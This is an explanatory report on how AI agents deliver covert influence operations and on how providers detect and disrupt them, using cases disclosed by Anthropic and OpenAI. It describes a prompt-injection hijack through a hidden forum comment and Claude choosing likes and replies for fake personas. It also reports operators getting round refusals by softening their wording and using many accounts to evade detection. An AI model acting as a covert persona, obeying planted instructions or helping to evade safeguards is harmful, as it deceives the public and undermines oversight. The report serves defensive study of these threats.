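# AI agents as delivery channels for influence operations, and the safeguards against them

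## How an AI agent can deliver political messages

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to shape public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties, advertising firms and private individuals run them, mostly through social media, news sites and messaging services. Much of the work is delivery, which includes opening accounts, deciding whom to address, choosing when to post and answering people who reply. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have already made the messages much easier to write. An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of actions towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out, so it can deliver the messages too.

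### Hiding the source

The definition depends on who is speaking, not on whether the message is true. Nimmo (2020) made a similar distinction in *The Breakout Scale*: influence operations rely at least partly on covert activity, while disinformation is the deliberate spreading of false information. A candidate who lies in a signed advertisement spreads disinformation, but voters can see who is lying. An influence operation can also use concerns that people sincerely hold. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, found an operation of Chinese origin amplifying existing worries about energy prices and the local effects of new data centres. A connected network falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Both count as influence operations because the people posting concealed who they were.

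*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gives a simple example. Someone opens a hundred social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country, and for a week all of them push the same political view. Each is an inauthentic account, meaning one that misleads others about who controls it. Such an account posts under a persona, an invented identity with its own biography and style. The campaign operator is the person or organisation running the effort, and the platform is the social network, advertising system, mail service or phone network that carries the messages.

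Sometimes the operator deceives the staff as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described a think tank called the Social Research Center that served as a front for a Russian group. Its employees in Latin America apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026). They wrote most of the center's original material themselves.

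Open campaigning can be as insistent as deceptive campaigning. A party may hire an agency, sort voters into groups, automate its posts and send ten thousand emails, and it is still campaigning openly if a recipient who asks who sent a message can get a true answer. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argued for policing deception on this basis, by looking at where messages come from and how accounts coordinate, so that platforms would not have to judge what is true. They conceded that genuine grassroots movements also coordinate, often in sudden bursts, and are hard to tell apart from manufactured ones.

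### The agent and its routes to an account

An AI agent runs in a loop, whereas a chatbot returns some text and stops. Suppose a town is about to vote on funding weekend hours at its library, and a volunteer with the Friends of the Library asks an agent to let residents know. With that request as its goal, the model writes a plan, then fetches the group's calendar by issuing a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. The result comes back as text and includes a public meeting nine days before the vote, so the model next drafts a notice for the meeting. The loop continues until the model judges the task complete, the software hits a limit or the volunteer stops it.

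A language model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so the agent's software saves notes to a file and loads them again later. The library's file might hold the opening hours and a rule to sign every post with the group's name. Anthropic found campaign operators using files of doctrine, which they reused almost word for word across hundreds of sessions, along with lists of banned words and approved sources. Such files let a persona keep the same hometown and opinions for months.

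An agent can reach an account in three ways:

- **A programming interface** is a channel that a platform provides for software. The program sends a structured request together with a key that identifies the account, so the platform can count the requests, cap them or cancel the key.
- **A browser the agent controls** gives it the ordinary website. The agent reads the page, clicks and types in a session where a person has already logged in, and so it can do nearly anything that person could do there.
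- **A connector** is software that lets an agent read from or act on an outside service, such as a mailbox or an advertising account. It usually sits on top of a programming interface and offers the model a short menu of actions, such as "list adverts" or "create advert".

A lot of automated posting involves no agent. Anthropic found that one operator in Bangladesh had a script that published videos through YouTube's programming interface on a schedule set a month ahead. Such a script repeats fixed steps, while an agent with the same access could check how the first videos did and change the rest.

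### From choosing an audience to private messages

Delivery breaks down into five functions, and the library campaign needs all of them.

The assistant first selects an audience. From the group's mailing list, it picks people who live near the branch and parents who once signed up for story hour. In the advertising account, it sets a radius of five miles around the building. A human organiser would do the same more slowly, and would be less likely to redo the selection every evening based on who had opened the last email.

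The assistant next schedules the messages. It sets one reminder for when postal ballots go out and another for the eve of the vote, and it times posts for seven in the evening because earlier ones drew more replies at that hour. It then publishes the material on the group's page, submits a notice to the local newspaper's events listing and buys a $40 advert. This is the step where the assistant spends money and strangers begin to see the message, and it is hard to undo.

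Once the posts are up, the assistant replies to other people. If a resident asks on the town forum whether the measure will raise taxes, the assistant answers under the group's name and notes that it is an automated helper. It can also like and share posts, which affects how popular a view appears and what the platform's ranking system shows to others.

The last function is contacting individuals. The assistant writes to thirty lapsed members one by one and continues the conversation with those who respond, and nobody else sees these exchanges.

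Nothing in the list is improper. If the agent instead removed the group's name and posted the forum replies as forty invented residents, its tool calls, schedules and adverts would stay almost the same. But the names on the messages would now be false, and software that inspects one action at a time may have no way to detect that.

### Who is in control of the agent

An assistant can cause harm that its user never wanted. The volunteer is a legitimate user, but if she tells the assistant to reach as many people as possible, it might email her entire personal address book, spend $400 instead of $40, or reply on the forum as though it were a neighbour. That reply would mislead readers just as a propagandist's would, even though she never meant to deceive anyone.

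An outsider might also hijack the assistant through prompt injection, which means hiding text in material an agent reads so that the agent mistakes it for an instruction. For example, someone could post a comment on the town forum with hidden text telling the assistant to email the mailing list that the vote has moved to another day. The assistant reads the forum looking for questions to answer, follows the hidden instruction and sends the email. Prompt injection works because the model receives its user's requests and a stranger's comments as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell which has authority. The email can do more harm than a fake account could, because the false date comes from a real group that residents trust.

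A campaign operator may also control everything. For example, a property developer who wants the library's site might set an agent to play those forty invented residents. The agent would be doing what the person in charge asked for. Because the developer could switch off any safeguard under their control, restraint has to come from somebody else, such as the platform, the law, or the model provider, which is the company that hosts the AI model and can refuse requests or close accounts. If the developer uses an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without its maker's supervision, there may be no provider able to refuse.

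Four controls recur in proposals for making agents safer:

- **Permission scoping** limits an agent to named actions on named resources for a set time, such as posting to the library group's page until polling day.
- **A spending limit** caps the money an agent can commit, and software outside the model enforces the cap.
- **Human confirmation** requires a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out.
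- **A tamper-evident log** is a record built so that an inspector can detect later changes or deletions.

The volunteer has reason to want all four. The developer has reason to want none of them, except perhaps the spending limit.

### Swarms

Schroeder and colleagues defined a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep persistent identities and memory. They coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies. They run with minimal human oversight, and they can operate across platforms.

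Older networks of inauthentic accounts, by contrast, relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Investigators found them largely because their accounts behaved so alike. These networks may also have had little effect. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, ran fake American accounts on Twitter, but 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues took this as a sign that cost and slow iteration limit human-run operations, though they noted that the agency also wanted to sow distrust. But the audience may have been narrow for other reasons, in which case cheaper labour would not have helped.

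None of the five properties requires deception. A library campaign that ran several openly labelled agents across email, Facebook and the town forum could have all of them, so only the word "malicious" excludes it from the definition. Schroeder and colleagues allowed for such benign uses, suggesting that tools that disclose what they are and impersonate nobody might help people who lack the time or the language skills take part in civic life. They also presented most of the harms from swarms as dependent on how platforms rank and reward content. The definition is best read as a description of a capability, which can then be compared with simulated networks and with the real operations that companies have disclosed.

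### The Breakout Scale

Outsiders can rarely tell what an operation was meant to achieve, and they cannot poll its audience while it is running. Nimmo's six-category Breakout Scale therefore measures how far a message spreads. An investigator looks for the insertion point, where the operator first planted the message, and then for breakout moments, when people outside the operation carry it into a new community.

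| Category | What the investigator observes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, with no spread beyond the first community | Posts on X with false claims about ChatGPT users' data (OpenAI) |
| Two | Spread between communities on one platform, or activity on several platforms with no spread | About a thousand fake X accounts and a fake news site aimed at Malaysia (Anthropic) |
| Three | Spread between communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before mainstream media covered it (Nimmo) |
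| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | A false story about Qatar's World Cup, planted on a fake website, which Reuters briefly reported (Nimmo) |
| Five | A politician, celebrity or other prominent figure repeats it | Donald Trump's 2016 claim that Google was suppressing bad news about Hillary Clinton, which the Russian outlet Sputnik had amplified (Nimmo) |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action follows, or the message includes a call for violence | The 2016 leak of hacked Democratic National Committee emails, after which the committee's chair resigned (Nimmo) |

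A rating describes an operation at one moment and can later rise or fall. It also measures potential rather than effect. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns, which puts the episode in Category Six, but fewer than a dozen protesters and perhaps 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. A high category doesn't imply deception either, since Nimmo meant the scale to work for any actor. The library campaign, for example, reaches Category Four if the town newspaper reports on it.

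The ratings also depend partly on judgement. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels across several platforms, but Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Under Nimmo's definitions, activity on many platforms without breakout belongs in Category Two. The higher rating makes sense only if some of those channels belonged to people outside the operation, and Anthropic could not fully identify them.

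Most operations that OpenAI tracks score a 1 or a 2. Johnson reported that the two OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 scored much higher, with the Russian think tank operation rated a 5 and an Iranian one a 4. The Iranian operators used at least seven fake journalist personas to place almost 100 articles with about a dozen real outlets. Readers often hardly reacted, so an operation can score a 4 while attracting very little visible interest.

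How much that matters depends on what the operators want. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether such campaigns influence public opinion, even where AI improves their quantity and quality. But *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes Russian operations as mostly trying to change what people talk about, and reports on a Clemson University study that followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. If the operators want attention, spread is close to the result they want, so it is reasonable to measure it.

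The Breakout Scale fits private contact much less well. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek virality but misses those that work by building relationships, joining communities or talking to people one at a time. Anthropic had called for new measures of this kind in April 2025. An agent that held a thousand conversations by direct message and persuaded half the people it spoke to could still be rated Category One.

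## A 2025 network in which Claude decided what fake accounts did

In April 2025 Anthropic announced that it had banned a customer who used Claude to run more than a hundred fake accounts on Facebook and X for paying clients. Claude wrote comments for the accounts, as chatbots had done for earlier operations, and also decided what each account should do about posts by real people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), which also covers job scams and malware, calls this "influence-as-a-service" business its most novel case.

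### From a persona's file to a like or a reply

The operator kept a structured record for each persona in JSON, a plain-text format that stores information under named fields, so a program can look up or change one item without touching the rest. Three Anthropic researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025) said the operator could track each persona's attributes, past engagement and political themes, and update them across many accounts at once. In the library example, the property developer's record for one of the forty invented residents might list her street, her views on council spending and the neighbours she had already argued with. The record served as Claude's memory of the persona, so the account looked like the same person from week to week.

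Anthropic's description implies roughly this sequence. Claude received a real user's post and a persona's details. It chose whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, depending on what the client wanted to promote. If it chose to comment, Claude wrote the comment in the persona's voice and native language. It could also write a prompt for one of two popular image generators and judge the resulting image. The operator's software then had to carry out the action, but Anthropic doesn't explain in its summary how posts reached Claude or how its decisions got back to Facebook and X.

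The operator also told the accounts to reply with humour or sarcasm when people accused them of being bots, according to The Hacker News, whereas an open campaign would have answered truthfully.

It is debatable whether this counts as a full AI agent. Anthropic described Claude as an "orchestrator" and wrote that users were starting to run such systems "semi-autonomously". But each decision, as described, was a choice among four options about one post. A full agent would also plan ahead and adjust to the results of its earlier actions. The engagement history would have given Claude some of the information it needed to do this, but Anthropic's summary contains no example of Claude doing it. The operator's own program may have controlled the process and called on Claude for one decision at a time.

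### Why choosing an action differs from writing a comment

A model that only writes comments leaves people to post them and to decide where each one should go, which takes a lot of labour. If each of a hundred accounts came across fifty posts a day, and a person needed ten seconds to judge each post, the 5,000 decisions alone would take about fourteen hours a day.

By choosing actions, Claude also shaped other parts of delivery. It helped select the audience by answering some posts and ignoring others, and it decided when accounts would engage. Likes and shares add no text, so a search for AI-written prose would miss an account that only liked posts. The evidence would be in the pattern of activity across accounts, which the platform is best placed to see.

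This sort of use may be easier for the model provider to recognise, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. A long series of requests about which invented person should like which political post is harder to explain as innocent. Because the operator used a hosted model to make these decisions, Anthropic had a record of them. It found the network using tools that summarise large volumes of conversations and reveal patterns of misuse, along with classifiers, which are programs that flag potentially harmful requests and answers.

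People still set up the system, gave the personas their political alignments and kept a separate set of narratives for each client. Claude helped to create the personas and keep them consistent, but it did not choose the causes. Somebody must also have found the clients and obtained the accounts, though Anthropic's summary does not describe either task.

### The clients and the reach

Anthropic identified at least four campaigns run for clients in several countries, all outside the United States. Some accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation. Others discussed energy security with Europeans or cultural identity with Iranians. The network also supported Albanian figures, attacked opposition figures in a European country that Anthropic did not name, and promoted development projects and politicians in Kenya.

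Anthropic would expect these themes from state-affiliated campaigns, but it could not confirm that any state was involved, and The Hacker News reported that the people behind the network remained unknown. The themes alone don't identify them, since either a government or a company with property to sell in the Emirates might pay for posts that praise the country's business climate.

The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real ones in several languages. Spread across a hundred personas, that is a few hundred real accounts each. The figure mostly measures the network's own activity, since a persona that likes a stranger's post counts as engaging with them even if they never notice. Anthropic did not report how many people replied, followed or changed their minds. No content went viral, but the operator favoured moderate political views and long-term engagement over virality. The network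 probably belongs in Category Two of Nimmo's scale, though that scale is poorly suited to a strategy that doesn't aim for virality.

### What AI did in the operations OpenAI reported in 2026

OpenAI's cases look quite different. In 2024 Nimmo, by then an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI helped operators produce and translate more material but did not solve their main problem, distribution. KQED reported his remark after OpenAI's first disclosures. The operations OpenAI described two years later mostly fit what he said.

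OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes ChatGPT users linked to Rybar, a Russian network, who generated batches of short comments. Accounts on X and Telegram then posted the comments as though from different parts of the world. Some posts drew tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch drew almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the posting account probably mattered more than the use of AI.

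The International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel, had a more elaborate front. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) traces its promotion to users in Russia, who used ChatGPT to generate posts about the institute for five platforms, replies to Substack writers and logos for a dozen Telegram channels. The website's articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI checked were copied from other publications, some under the wrong author's name. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found at least three of its current and former experts on the institute's roster, none of whom had heard of it. The social media posts got few views, but the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

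In the Russian "false front" case of October 2026, the operators used ChatGPT mainly for office work. They wrote reports for an unknown superior with it, and OpenAI did not see its models producing the content in most of the campaigns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators also generated fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to bring official denials, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

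The operation's Category Five rating came from an episode that began with an email. The operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that after a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The message spread through a forged sender, a school, reporters and a politician, and didn't need a large network of automated accounts. OpenAI found matching press coverage, but it also found the operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with,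 so their reports are weak evidence of what they caused.

The Iranian operators in the October report tried two methods at once. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles and draft pitches to editors, and to generate batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The articles appeared in outlets including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, while the comments attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI rated the commenting only Category Two, but the articles Category Four. The same people used the same model for both, so the difference probably came from the outlets' existing audiences. Like the 2025 network, the operation looked to OpenAI like a commercial service for hire, but here the editors it had deceived made the final decision about publication.

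AI did move closer to delivery in a few of OpenAI's cases. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several social networks. ChatGPT helped build these tools, but ordinary software would have run them. In the data-centre operation mentioned earlier, OpenAI found that AI had helped plan how Facebook personas would build an audience and amplify one another. The February report also includes a Cambodian romance scam in which a chatbot posing as a receptionist spoke to men who had clicked on an advert. Human scammers using ChatGPT then pressed the men for money. The scam had no political aim, but it shows that an operator can automate the first conversation and leave the harder ones to people.

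### Which pattern is more common

In published cases, people more often run the distribution themselves and use AI to write, translate and report. Most of the OpenAI cases above fit this pattern, and the 2025 network is the clearest exception. OpenAI wrote that its two October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", and that AI made some of the work easier.

Operators have a plausible reason to work this way. Bot Mutiny reported OpenAI's finding, from 30 covert operations exposed over two and a half years, that operations that place material in real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. An operator who believes this has more use for a good pitch letter than for a system that makes thousands of decisions about likes. The 2025 operator wanted lasting relationships with ordinary users, and building them consisted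 mostly of making these small decisions.

But the published cases are a poor sample, because OpenAI directly sees only what customers ask ChatGPT to do and has to reconstruct the rest from public posts and the customers' own documents. Its February report describes a Chinese law enforcement effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, which also used AI models running on its own equipment. ChatGPT had refused to help the user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it. If one of the other models was choosing targets or scheduling posts, OpenAI could not have seen it directly. Some of the distribution that looks like human work in these reports may therefore have been automated on another system.

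The choice of cases can also make unusual networks look more common than they are. Anthropic wrote that it chose its 2025 examples because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, and an unusual network does that better than another case of translated comments. Readers therefore can't use either company's reports to estimate rates, such as the share of influence operations in which a model picks the actions.

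Careless operators are also more likely to get caught. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians had used AI as a shortcut and that this "helped get them caught". Operators who never describe their work to a hosted chatbot are less likely to appear in a provider's report.

Outsiders can check some disclosures better than others. OpenAI did not name the outlets that had published the Iranian articles, but reporters traced several of them. NPR reported that NBC News had counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in one outlet, the Middle East Monitor. Anthropic's summary of the 2025 network names no accounts or clients, so the evidence that Claude was directing the accounts comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

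## Choosing audiences, scheduling and placing: three operations disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed nine influence operations that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It published website addresses, account names and other traces from many of them, which gives outsiders more to check. Three of the operations each show one delivery function especially well. A platform aimed at Malaysia selected audiences, one person in Bangladesh scheduled videos, and a French advertising agency allegedly placed articles on news sites it had invented. In all three, Claude did less of the delivery than the scale of the operation suggests, because much of its work was writing code or text that ordinary software then used.

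### Choosing voters in Malaysia

Anthropic linked the Malaysian platform to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and said the company sold access to it. The platform was disguised as a tool for countering disinformation, but in its own documents the operator advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem".

The operator loaded census figures, election data and millions of voter records into the platform and used them to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The profiles focused on race, religion and royalty, the country's most sensitive political subjects. Anthropic did not explain where the voter records came from. Otherwise, parties in many countries openly do something similar, combining census data with past election results to decide where to campaign and what to talk about there.

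However, the operator may have had detailed profiles but no precise way to reach the audiences it had chosen. It had about a thousand fake accounts on X, or fewer than five per constituency, and who sees a public post on X depends on followers and the ranking system. Targeted adverts or mailing lists could have reached one constituency's voters, but Anthropic's description mentions neither.

Claude's part was largely software engineering. The operator used Claude Code, a version of Claude that works as a programming agent, to build dashboards for managing the fake accounts and tracking their likes and views. Claude also helped build the constituency system and the software that made new accounts look established before the operator used them. People supplied the data, decided whom to promote or attack, and chose the settings. Anthropic wrote that the operator used Claude to build and run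 the account network, but did not specify which daily decisions Claude made. Once the code existed, an ordinary program could have produced the likes and views. In the network that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, by contrast, Claude made a new decision about each post.

Malaysia Pulse, a fake news site whose domain dates from 10 May 2026, used Claude more continuously. Software collected real Malaysian articles, Claude rewrote them several times, and the site published the results under invented bylines. The site also republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets, including Sputnik and Xinhua, without naming the source. Separately, the operator had Claude revise fake intelligence dossiers that made false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude researched some of the allegations and found nothing to corroborate them.

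One dashboard option set how many artificial views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account, and a dashboard for a senior government official recorded figures in the millions. These counts came from the operator's tools, and Anthropic could not verify them. A company selling views also has a commercial reason to display large numbers.

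Even a correct count would be weak evidence about Malaysian voters, because artificial views don't come from interested people. At most, a million of them make a post look popular to readers and perhaps to the ranking system. Customers can also buy fake engagement without any AI agent. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that buys fake engagement to test platforms, found in its sixth annual evaluation that it was still widely available. X removed about half of the fake accounts and interactions that the researchers identified, so a seller's running total may include activity that the platform later deletes.

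The Turkish company denied involvement, according to The Straits Times' *AI influence operation targeting voters a threat to Malaysia, says MCA* (2026). It blamed a similarity of names, according to DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Türk şirketine seçim manipülasyonu suçlaması*. The headline of 12punto's *Anthropic’ten Türkiye bağlantılı seçim manipülasyonu iddiası* (2026) calls the firm that issued the denial BBS Teknoloji, which is similar but not identical to the name Anthropic gave. There may be two companies, or one company whose denial conflicts with Anthropic's evidence.

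Nobody has publicly identified the paying customer either. The request for a million views favoured the prime minister, but this is weak evidence that he or his party ordered it, because a seller might also produce such numbers to impress a prospective client. The operator was seeking a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator at the time. Anthropic found no evidence that the operator got one, and the regulator denied any involvement.

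### Queuing videos in Bangladesh

The Bangladeshi operation was much smaller. One person in Gaibandha District ran it to support the Awami League, the party that lost power in the 2024 uprising. The operator used invented stories to smear the party's rivals as foreign agents or would-be Taliban. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or paid for the work. The operator chose video because the intended audience was rural supporters with limited literacy. The operator wanted the stories to be simple "so even village people understand" and wrote in internal messages that "no one knows the news is fake".

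The work went through a fixed series of steps:

1. A program called "fake_news_3.py" sent requests to Claude through its programming interface. Each batch came back with 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 descriptions of images.
2. Another company's model probably turned the descriptions into pictures, since Claude did not generate images.
3. The material moved through a fixed set of cloud-storage folders, and software converted it into audio and video.
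4. A separate script queued the finished videos on YouTube about a month ahead. It ran on a continuous integration service, which programmers normally use to test new code automatically.

Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, or about a hundred batches. The operator spread them over 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and detection, so each account produced only three or four batches on average. Claude invented the news, but a timer controlled when the videos appeared, and nothing in the published report shows Claude choosing the times.

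Anthropic described the operation as semi-autonomous, with minimal human oversight after setup. That is accurate, but running on a fixed schedule requires little oversight. The operation could not respond to events, which would be a serious handicap for a real news channel but matters less when the stories are invented.

The long queue also makes account bans, the model provider's main remedy, less effective. Anthropic's bans cut off new stories from Claude, but the upload script did not need Claude, so videos already in the queue could presumably still have gone out until YouTube or the service running the script intervened. Anthropic shared indicators with the platforms but did not report what happened to the remaining videos.

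### Placing articles on invented news sites

Placement means putting a message where readers will mistake it for something else, such as independent news. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the material and spread it.

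Claude wrote some of these articles from scratch and adapted others from the work of real reporters. The prompts all specified the same form, with JSON fields, web formatting, an exact length and three or four links to other pages on the site. Because every answer had that form, ordinary software could publish it without a person handling the text. Anthropic concluded that the articles were designed to improve the sites' search engine rankings.

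Besides translating stories, the network slanted the same story in opposite political directions for different audiences, added politics to stories that had none, and moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. In the library example, a report that the council had postponed its decision on weekend hours might appear on one site as proof that officials waste money on libraries, and on another as proof that officials neglect them.

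An agency would once have needed writers who knew each language and each country's debates to do this at the same volume. The model's output mattered more to delivery here than in the other two operations, because each version had to suit a particular site's audience. The agency still chose the countries, focusing mainly on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo. It also built the sites and supplied the accounts that shared the links.

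The timing of publication helped expose the network. On 11 September 2025 its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. They varied the tone for different regions, while accounts on X distributed the links. The domains were also registered from France within ten weeks in mid-2025. The sites all ran on a single installation of the publishing software, and an identifier in it tied them to one operator account. The published evidence therefore connects the sites to each other more firmly than to LKM.

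It is also unclear who paid. Anthropic concluded that the network changed its politics to suit its customers, and it found signs of a customer with a stake in the Congo–Rwanda conflict. The sites published 318 articles about Congo that mostly supported its government, and most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first few weeks had some tie to the country. But the Congo articles make up less than 4% of the total. Other clients may have paid for the rest, or the agency may have been building sites with good search rankings to offer to clients later. Anthropic could not confirm any customer and found no evidence that a government directed the network.

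The people running LKM's network published articles on their own sites, so unlike the Iranian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026, they did not have to persuade editors. But those sites had no established readership.

### Refusals and how Anthropic found the operations

Of the three cases, Anthropic reported refusals only in the Malaysian one. Claude refused some requests fully and others in part. It identified one dossier as material for political defamation and objected to language that openly evoked a psychological operation. The operator then negotiated milder wording and kept building towards the same capability.

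Something similar happened in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-speaking operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. The refusal helped somewhat, since it kept names out of that text. The benefit is less clear in Malaysia, because a dashboard can manage fake accounts just as well when its builder describes it in neutral language.

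Many of the requests also fell into the "gray zone" that OpenAI had described, since marketing firms want dashboards that count likes, and publishers want articles of an exact length with links to related pages. That ambiguity is less of an excuse in the Bangladesh case, where the requests were for batches of fabricated political news. Anthropic did not report whether Claude ever objected to these requests or what reason the program gave for them.

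Anthropic therefore relied heavily on noticing patterns across requests. It found the Malaysian account through its internal detections and the other two operations through its own investigations. Automation made the Bangladesh operation productive but also repetitive, and Anthropic listed the format of the output among the operation's identifying features. Anthropic expected the operator to open new accounts, which seems reasonable given the 29 already used, and built detections for the same behaviour.

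Other organisations sometimes spotted an operation first. Anthropic found a Kenyan campaign through a tip from OpenAI about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after earlier misuse. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, supplied the lead in the Central African case. An operator banned by one AI company can move to another, but is easier to detect if the companies share what they know.

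### Most of the material reached few real people

Anthropic found that most of the content it discovered across the nine operations drew little or no authentic engagement. It gave Breakout Scale ratings for eight of them:

| Category | Operation | Main channels |
|---|---|---|
| One | Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Fake accounts on one platform |
| Two | The Malaysian platform | X accounts, Malaysia Pulse and a YouTube channel with one video |
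| Two | The network traced to LKM | About 70 news sites and more than 300 X accounts |
| Two | A campaign linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | The group's own broadcasters and social media accounts |
| Three | The Bangladeshi video operation | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| Three | Three Iranian state-aligned efforts | Iranian messaging services and foreign social networks |
| Three | A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | About 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation |
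| Four | Russian state-aligned propaganda in the Central African Republic | An FM radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets |

The material reached its largest authentic audiences when state media carried it on radio or television. As in OpenAI's cases, material that reached many people was usually carried by a channel that already had a large audience. In the one operation without a rating, staff and contractors used Claude to edit material for Russian state outlets. The pieces that Anthropic could match to published content ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that was broadcast on air.

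Nimmo's scale rates operations by their movement into new communities, not by audience size. The exiled Iranian group, which also used a shared AI agent to impersonate an activist, had satellite radio and broadcast television, so it could have had many viewers and still remained in Category Two.

Early intervention explains some of the poor results. Anthropic often sees operations while their operators are still building them, and it stopped several before they could gather an audience. Malaysia Pulse was less than four months old at the end of the period the disclosures cover. When an operation fails because somebody closed its accounts, we can learn little about how it would have done otherwise.

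That explanation is less convincing for the LKM network. Its sites and supporting accounts dated from the middle of 2025, and Anthropic's disclosures cover only operations it disrupted from December onwards. The network therefore had at least four months to attract readers and published thousands of articles, yet most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little observable engagement. Search rankings can take time to build, so the sites might have gained readers later. Still, the case suggests that a model can do most of the work of filling 70 websites without getting people to visit them.

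This result can't be generalized to all influence operations. Anthropic chose the cases it considered most notable and novel, and said they were not typical misuse. If even these mostly failed to find an audience, routine attempts may do worse. But these cases, like those in the earlier disclosures, don't include operators who avoided detection.

### What a model provider cannot see

A provider has unusually good evidence of intent. For instance, Anthropic could see that the Bangladeshi operator had described the output as "fake news", whereas YouTube received only a finished video. But Anthropic and OpenAI cannot directly observe an operation once it is live, while the platforms have records of who watched, shared or replied.

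Anthropic found no evidence that the work of the operator in Gaibandha, Bangladesh, reached a wider audience, but it could not identify all the channels that had published the work and may have missed some viewers. Other fabricated videos, with no known connection to the operator, did reach viewers in the country. Graphika's *Deepfakes, Noise, and Doubt*, an analysis of AI in three recent elections, describes two AI-generated clips that appeared among ordinary election updates with no indication that they were fake, although a Bangladeshi fact-checking agency had flagged both.

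A provider's records may also not show who ultimately paid, and the Malaysian case shows how hard it can be for anyone else to find out. Two days after the disclosure, The Straits Times reported that Neow Choo Seong, a politician in the Malaysian Chinese Association, had demanded that the government explain why a private technology company identified the operation before the authorities did. He also called for a joint investigation by the communications regulator, the national cybersecurity agency and the police.

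By mid-November the communications ministry was telling parliament that the regulator was still seeking more information from Anthropic before deciding what to do. Tjekdet's *AI-chatbot blev misbrugt til at sprede politisk propaganda* (2026), which carried the news agency AFP's account, noted that Anthropic had not disclosed when the operation began or how long it lasted. Anthropic had published domains, hosting addresses and fake account names, which gave investigators some leads. But those details point most directly to the infrastructure, and the regulator would still need to establish who had commissioned the operation.

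On 23 November the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, told parliament that the regulator had made no further progress because Anthropic had not responded. An opposition member complained that Teo had given the same answer on 11 November (Morden, 2026, *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response*). Teo replied that she could say more only if there were new developments.

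## Contacting people: an impersonated activist and tests of AI persuasion

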